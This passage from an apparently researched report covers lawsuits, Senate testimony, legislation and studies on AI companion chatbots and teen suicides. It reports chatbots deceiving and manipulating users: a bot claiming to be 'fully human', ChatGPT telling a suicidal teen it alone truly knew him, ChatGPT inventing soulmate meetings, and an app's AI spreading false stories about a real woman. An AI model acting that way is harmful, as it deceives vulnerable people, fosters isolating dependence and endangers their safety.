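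The study has produced no public findings so far. Such reports often take years, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned at the outset, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was still calling this one forthcoming in June 2026. In Miller and Swift (2026), *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, he argued that legislators need empirical evidence because the debate has revolved around anecdotes and high-profile incidents. That is a fair criticism of how SB 243 came about, since its floor analysis cited four cases. Meanwhile, Congress and the states have been writing rules for more than a year without the evidence the FTC set out to collect. Character Technologies, one of the seven companies in the study, may no longer own its app by the time the report comes out.

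CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (30 September 2026) describes a later investigation that appears to be separate from the agency's companion study.

### The Senate hearing of 16 September 2025

Six days after the FTC's orders, three parents testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Two experts also testified, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. Hawley had invited company representatives, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but no company sent anyone. Nobody at the hearing disputed the parents' accounts, and every senator who spoke was sympathetic. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), is therefore a good record of what the parents wanted and what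 senators promised, but not of the defendants' side of the lawsuits.

The first parent, one of the Texas plaintiffs, testified as "Jane Doe" and had never spoken publicly before. Her son had begun to harm himself after months on Character.AI and was living in a residential treatment centre. She and her husband had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and their son had no social media. She told the senators that she sued after learning about Garcia, who, she said, "gave me the courage to start my own fight".

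Doe's testimony shows more directly than any other how one case led to another. She confirmed that Garcia's story had prompted the Texas suit, at least for her own family. She did not tell the senators how she had learned about Garcia. She may have heard of her through Segall's interview, which had been out for about seven weeks when Doe sued, or through the Times, television or a lawyer.

Garcia told the senators that chatbots had groomed her son and that the company was withholding his last messages from her as trade secrets, though her lawyers had read them. She testified that the chatbot never told Setzer that it was AI or that he should talk to a human. That may be true of the Daenerys bot, but a therapist character on the same app had suggested he turn to family, friends and a hotline. She also said the court had rejected the company's free-speech argument "so far", but Judge Conway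 had only declined to accept it at an early stage.

Raine called ChatGPT a "suicide coach" for his son Adam. He wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. Senator Amy Klobuchar, drawing on Raine's written testimony, noted that ChatGPT had also referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times. She took this to mean that the system had detected that Adam needed help and kept encouraging him anyway.

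Doe testified that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration by relying on a contract that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. Hawley asked whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks", and she agreed, although a liability cap is not an offer. Nobody objected to the description, and by the end of the session Senator Marsha Blackburn was calling the offer a slap in the face.

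The parents wanted somewhat different things. Doe asked for safety testing and outside certification before release, and for the right to go to court instead of private arbitration. Garcia wanted companies to publish their internal research and verify ages so that nobody under 18 could use chatbots. Raine considered parental controls a bare minimum, because he would not want a bot to talk to a 20-year-old that way either. A law that protects only minors would not address his concern, and several of the people in the later suits against OpenAI were adults.

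Most of the senators' proposals concerned the right to sue. Richard Durbin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, described his AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm their systems cause. Hawley had his own bill to let victims and their parents sue. Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal were promoting the Kids Online Safety Act, which would impose a duty of care on online platforms. The Senate had passed an earlier version 91 to 3, but it stalled in the House. Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded documents on chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) gives the parents' testimony as his reason.

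No one mentions Segall in the hearing's oral record. Garcia appeared as a plaintiff and a mother, and did not need a journalist to introduce her to the subcommittee. If the interview helped at all, it did so earlier, by making Garcia better known.

### Congress since the hearing

On 28 October 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, require them to check users' ages, and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. These measures are close to what Garcia had asked for six weeks earlier. On 29 October, Character.AI announced its own ban on open-ended chat for minors.

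The bill did not quickly lead to a federal law. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) still described a policy vacuum in Congress, and senators kept introducing proposals. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act on 23 June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) presents the act as a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. A month later, Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill that would forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or take part in romantic exchanges with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

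The House and Senate also disagree about how much companies should have to do to protect children from chatbots, though nearly everyone in Congress seems to favour protecting them. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House passed its package by a wide margin on 29 June. On 5 August a Senate committee approved four bills of its own, covering addictive design, AI chatbots and other issues. One of them, the Kids Online Safety Act, went to the Senate floor on a unanimous vote, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

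### The states and the threat of federal override

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. A California bill, SB 300, would amend the section of the state's chatbot law, SB 243, that contains the disclosure rules, the suicide protocol and the protections for minors. The bill passed the state Senate in January 2026 and had reached the Assembly's appropriations committee by July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

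Ambrose thinks much of this activity repeats the mistakes of social media regulation. She opposes age verification and blanket bans, warns of "moral panic", and thinks a patchwork of state laws would burden companies while doing little to protect children. She prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better tools for parents. Her concern about a patchwork has some basis, since New York and California already differ on who must see a reminder and who can sue. Her faith in parental tools is harder to reconcile with the cases, because Doe had used the controls available to her and Setzer's parents had searched his phone, but neither family knew what to look for.

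Companies that dislike the patchwork of state laws have looked to the federal government to override them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. At the September hearing, Klobuchar asked whether any witness thought it was a good idea to stop states from acting. Garcia and Raine said no, and no one spoke in favor. President Trump revived the idea that December with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation to override state laws, but exempted child-safety protections from that legislation.

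*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the latest attempt to override state AI laws. In exchange, the September 2026 draft from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The effect on families like Garcia's would depend heavily on the exemptions from the override. The right to sue under SB 243 exists only in California law, and Garcia's wrongful-death claim rested on Florida law. If families could not enforce the federal duty of care themselves, it would be a poor substitute for either.

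## 2025 and 2026: Segall's later coverage and the dispute over how these cases are told

Segall returned to chatbots in 2026 with a weekly podcast, *Mostly Human with Laurie Segall*, which began on 26 March, according to her company, Mostly Human. In April she relaunched the company as a "creator-led" business about how AI affects people's lives.

On 2 April she released a long interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recorded at his home. iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026), the press release for the episode, advertises questions about "AI's Human Toll". Altman told her he didn't know when he would let his son talk to AI, but would rather be "on the late end of what's reasonable". The release does not mention the Raine family's suit, in which Altman is a defendant. That omission is odd given how the interview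 was billed, though a press release includes only highlights and the suit may have come up anyway.

In Katie Couric Media's *Inside Sam Altman's Revealing New Interview*, Segall recalled challenging Altman on OpenAI's wish to curb state AI laws. She had spent many hours with victims of sexually explicit deepfakes, whose only recourse had been state laws while Congress lagged. Altman told her that they disagreed, and she confirmed this to Couric's site. Much the same argument could be made for California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, but Segall's example was deepfakes.

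Segall doesn't seem to have made an episode about the Raine case, the Senate hearing, SB 243, the FTC's study or Character Technologies' Chapter 11 filing of October 2026. Harris briefly mentioned Adam Raine in his episode that May, and a guest the following week mentioned Character.AI's limits on teenagers. Her later work is otherwise about different subjects. Mostly Human's *AI Was My Stalker* is about a woman who had never used the companion app Sesame. The app's AI told users invented stories about her, and some users believed them and tried to find her, so she had to disappear. Segall also has a deepfake series with Paris Hilton. In *Technology Is Outpacing the News Cycle*, Swant treats the series as a test of Segall's new business model.

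### Segall's views and Harris's

Harris, rather than Segall, supplies most of the theory in the May 2026 episode on AI companions. He argues that social media companies competed for attention and that AI companies now compete for attachment, meaning the place a parent, close friend or partner has as the person someone wants to tell about their day. He thinks companies want that place because it keeps people using the product and because intimate conversations are useful training data. Segall repeats the phrase about hacking attachment in her introduction, but Mostly Human attributes the idea to Harris in its description of the episode.

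Her explanation of the appeal is simpler and comes from years of interviewing people: "We just want to be seen." She thinks it can be healing for people to tell someone what they rarely get to tell anyone, and that chatbots are powerful because they offer this at any hour. She told Harris that she herself talks to ChatGPT "all the time", about business and about a relative's illness, and that she is "so addicted to this". She said her husband jokes that it is the third party in their marriage. This experience makes her a better source on the appeal than Harris, who describes it mostly from the outside.

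Segall also makes the comparison with social media herself. In Mostly Human's *My AI Boyfriend* (2026), released a week after the Harris episode, she calls AI "the new social media" and adds that it could turn out well or badly. She worries that companies with huge valuations need people to keep coming back. She also worries that, while a social media feed shows users opinions they already hold, a chatbot that goes along with everything gives them only versions of themselves. Her guest Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies how people relate to AI at MIT, agreed and pointed out that a feed is at least limited to things other people have made.

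Segall is more positive than Harris about the benefits. She told him that many people can't afford a therapist and that AI could widen access to help. He agreed for tools built around structured exercises, such as those of cognitive behavioural therapy, provided the software doesn't pretend to have feelings. He also wants laws to do much more than prevent suicides. For example, he wants to get rid of typing dots and stop bots from claiming to hold a therapist's licence, and he thinks policy should start from what healthy social development requires. Those rules would restrict chatbot design more than SB 243, which mostly requires disclosures and crisis referrals.

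*My AI Boyfriend* opens with Segall at a pop-up dating café run by Ava, a companion startup. A character named John soon called her "baby" and kept complimenting her smile. Another, Claire, said she was "fully human", and when Segall objected, Claire's reply began "Caught me." The conversations mostly made Segall want human company. But she also interviewed Christopher, a married man who uses a companion app once a week with his wife's knowledge and believes it helps his marriage. Later she asked the MIT researchers whether "we" were oversimplifying the story of AI companionship, and told them many people were benefiting from it.

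This emphasis differs from that of the Harris episode, though Segall recorded both for the same series. Some of the difference probably comes from the guests. Pataranutaporn gave Segall a more mixed picture than Harris did, although her circle of experts overlaps with that of the Center for Humane Technology. She had first consulted him while working on Setzer's story, and he has also appeared on the centre's podcast.

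### The "replace your mom" line

Harris told Segall that Character.AI's slide deck for investors contained the line "We're not trying to replace Google. We're trying to replace your mom." He attributed the line to Noam Shazeer and took it to mean the company wanted to replace its users' closest relationship.

Shazeer did make the remark in a 2023 interview, but as a joke, which he then took back. That is weaker evidence than a slide in an investor pitch, which would have been a considered statement of what the company intended to sell. Garcia's lawyers could have used such a slide to argue that the company intended to make users dependent. The retracted joke shows, at most, how a founder liked to talk about the product, though it has some value as evidence because it fits with other things former colleagues reported about Shazeer's attitude to safety.

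Harris may have seen a deck that repeats the line. On Mostly Human, he gives no date for the deck and doesn't explain how he knows what was in it. Segall could easily have asked him, but she went straight on to ask why the products are so addictive. An automated summary of the episode now lists the sentence as a quotation from Shazeer "via investor pitch", so anyone who relies on the summary will take the slide as established fact.

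In the same conversation, Harris also described Character.AI as a project that Google spun out because it was too risky for the brand, with the children's conversations meant to flow back into Google's models. In fact, the founders left because Google's caution frustrated them. Garcia did allege that Google had helped the company early on, but that would not show that Google planned to harvest data through a spin-off.

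### Objections to the way these stories are told

Critics have mostly faulted campaigners, plaintiffs' lawyers and the press in general, not Segall, but some of their objections apply to things she or her guests have said.

The World Health Organization advises journalists not to present a suicide as the result of a single cause, partly because vulnerable readers may come to see suicide as a natural response to that cause. Segall told Harris that Garcia had "just lost her son to an unhealthy relationship with a chatbot". Harris went further and said ChatGPT had "kind of persuaded" Adam Raine to die. Neither mentioned anything else in the boys' lives. The WHO also discourages journalists from reporting the contents of suicide notes, and Setzer's last exchange with the Daenerys bot, which Segall retold on air, is close to a suicide note.

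The reply is that these are also stories about a product, and nobody can report an alleged defect without describing what the product did. A road-safety reporter would describe faulty brakes even if the driver was also tired. Garcia's lawyers didn't claim, and didn't need to claim, that the app was the only cause. The final exchange is probably the most important evidence in the case, so leaving it out would protect the company as well as vulnerable readers. This seems to justify covering the deaths and quoting sparingly from the chats, but it doesn't justify the single-cause wording, which Segall could have avoided by adding a clause.

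Another complaint is about words like "abuse" and "grooming", which normally imply an intent to harm. A language model has no such intent, and readers who come to see the bot as the culprit may also overlook the people who designed it. CHT used "abused" in its description of the original interview, and Garcia told the Senate that chatbots had groomed her son. In CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025), Juliana Peralta's parents say the bots often behaved like "a digital predator".

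People who use such words can answer that they are describing what happened to the child. PolitiFact quotes a message in which Adam Raine told ChatGPT that it was his only friend, apart perhaps from his brother. ChatGPT replied, in 384 words, that his brother had met only the version of him he let people see, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything. The reply ended, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." A parent would be alarmed if an adult wrote that to a lonely 16-year-old, and the message could have cut Adam off from his brother whether or not ChatGPT has a mind.

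Iowa PBS carried an interview with an adult user, identified as Scott, who makes the same point about a good effect. He credits a companion called Serena with helping him stay in his marriage until his wife got help. He said he knew Serena was "just code running on a server somewhere", but the words still had a real effect on him.

So "grooming" may be a fair comparison for the effect, but it describes the mechanism poorly. On Segall's podcast, Pataranutaporn suggested a better description, which places responsibility on people who can change the product. He told her that people who believe they are dating an AI companion are actually dating the company that made it, because the company's policies and training shape how the model behaves.

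Ambrose and the critics Roose mentioned see a moral panic over chatbots, similar to those in which parents and politicians blamed rock songs and role-playing games for teenage deaths. Segall in effect answers that the right precedent is social media, which the public worried about too late. Jennifer Pfister, who manages the MIT programme, told Segall that nobody had protected Pfister's generation when they joined Facebook as teenagers. Segall's answer depends on social media having seriously harmed teenagers' mental health. Harris treats this as settled, but researchers still disagree about how much harm it did.

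A better reply doesn't need the comparison. A song is the same for every listener, and a worried parent can play it, but a chatbot writes something new for each user, in private, and no one at the company has read it before the child does. It also leaves a transcript, so these cases have a record of what the product did when a teenager was in danger, which nobody had for Dungeons & Dragons. The earlier panics are a good reason to ask for evidence, but we can't infer from them what the transcripts will contain.

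The last objection is that most coverage began with teenagers who died and left out the many adults who are harmed, often by false beliefs. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) is about a screenwriter named Small. ChatGPT told her that her soulmate would meet her in Carpinteria, California, and nobody came. It then sent her to a Los Angeles bookstore on 24 May at 3:14 p.m., and she waited there too. When she confronted it with both failures, it agreed with her.

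Reporters often call the severe cases "AI psychosis". Maggie Harrison Dupré, who has covered many of them, explained in Maximum Fun's *Depresh Mode Ep. 227 Maggie Harrison Dupre* (2025) that the term is not an official diagnosis. She uses it for crises marked by delusion and mania, some of which become full psychosis. Age limits would not help people in these crises.

Users who are content with their companions also get left out. 404 Media's *The Tragedy and Ecstasy of AI Companions (with Bridget Todd)* asks whether they are deluding themselves or looking for something else. On her show, Segall read two posts from such users. One writer had a family, hobbies and a fulfilling job and loved an AI anyway. The other was retired, was "having a blast" and didn't care what anyone thought.

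This objection is fair to the 2024 interview and to much of the coverage around it, though it is reasonable for a reporter to start with the case in front of her. It is less fair to Segall's work in 2026. *AI Was My Stalker* is about deluded users and an adult victim, and the dating episode spends a good deal of time on contented users. Harris also talked about adults who became convinced they had solved climate change.

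### Research on companion use and wellbeing

About half a billion people have downloaded companion chatbots, according to Science Friday, though some may have used them for only a few minutes. Iowa PBS cites a study in which almost one in five adults had used AI to simulate a romantic relationship.

The best-known figures on American teenagers come from Common Sense Media, which surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third had chosen to discuss something important with a companion instead of a person, but 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with companions. Common Sense campaigns for restrictions on these products, and its representative at the Senate hearing called the risks to children "unacceptable". His written testimony cites Roose's article when describing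 harm already documented (Torney, 2025). The survey didn't measure how companions affect the teenagers who use them.

Pataranutaporn's group studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. They analysed more than a thousand posts, according to Haseltine's *How People Are Finding Love in Artificial Minds*. Segall was struck that over 10% of the people studied had developed feelings by accident, while using AI for ordinary work. Many described feeling less lonely and getting unconditional support. People who post in a forum for AI partners are likely to be happier with theirs than people who gave up or came to harm, so although the study is good evidence that some users feel better, it can't reliably show how many do.

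Yutong Zhang and colleagues circulated their study of Character.AI in 2025 as *The Rise of AI Companions*, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. The 2025 version draws on a survey of 1,131 users, 244 of whom also donated their chats, a total of 4,363 sessions. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the bots for companionship, and those who did so tended to report lower wellbeing. The association was stronger among people who used the app heavily, disclosed more about themselves or had little human support.

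This is the closest match to Setzer's situation among the large studies, but a survey taken at one time can't show the direction of cause. Lonely people may turn to AI companions because they are already unhappy, the companions may make them unhappier, or both.

Experiments can provide better evidence because researchers assign the conditions. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Talking about personal matters made people slightly lonelier than open-ended chat did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the bot. People who chose to use the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This last result is quoted most often, but it isn't really experimental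 because the researchers did not assign the amount of use.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano at Princeton ran a smaller trial with an actual companion app. They had 183 people either talk to a companion or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks, and found no significant effect on the participants' social lives. The result is mildly reassuring about light use, but it is little evidence about use as heavy as Setzer's, which was far more than ten minutes a day by the summer of 2023.

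None of this can settle whether a chatbot caused a particular death. The experiments were short and enrolled adults, and suicide is rare enough that even a large increase in risk would not show up among a thousand people in a month. Counting deaths among users doesn't help much either, because some would be expected even if the app had no effect. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the suicide rate among Americans aged 14 to 18 at 9 per 100,000 in 2021, and Character.AI had about 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18. If each account belonged to a different teenager at average risk, about 190 of them would die by suicide in a year. Many accounts were surely inactive or duplicates, so the true figure would be lower.

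Pataranutaporn's colleagues, who have studied what happens when a companion disappears, told Segall that users grieve when a company changes or withdraws a model. The distress depends partly on how human the bot seems to them and how final the ending feels. One colleague thought Character.AI was right to restrict minors but should have considered more carefully how the change would affect them. Setzer died days after his parents took his phone, and the New York teenager known as Nina attempted suicide after her mother cut off her access. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and the parents had good reasons to act, but the cases suggest that families and companies should plan for the period after access ends. Pataranutaporn proposed, for instance, that the app encourage users to tell a person what they had been telling the bot.

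His group also tests how models respond to users in psychological trouble. He told Segall that models now encourage self-harm less often than they did a year earlier, and that "all the ones that had lawsuits had improved quite significantly". They still do badly with anorexia, psychosis and addiction, and openly released models, which anyone can modify, score very low. The companies that families sued are also among the largest, with the most money to spend on safety, so the lawsuits may not explain all of the improvement. But he sees the most progress on suicide, which is what the families sued over.
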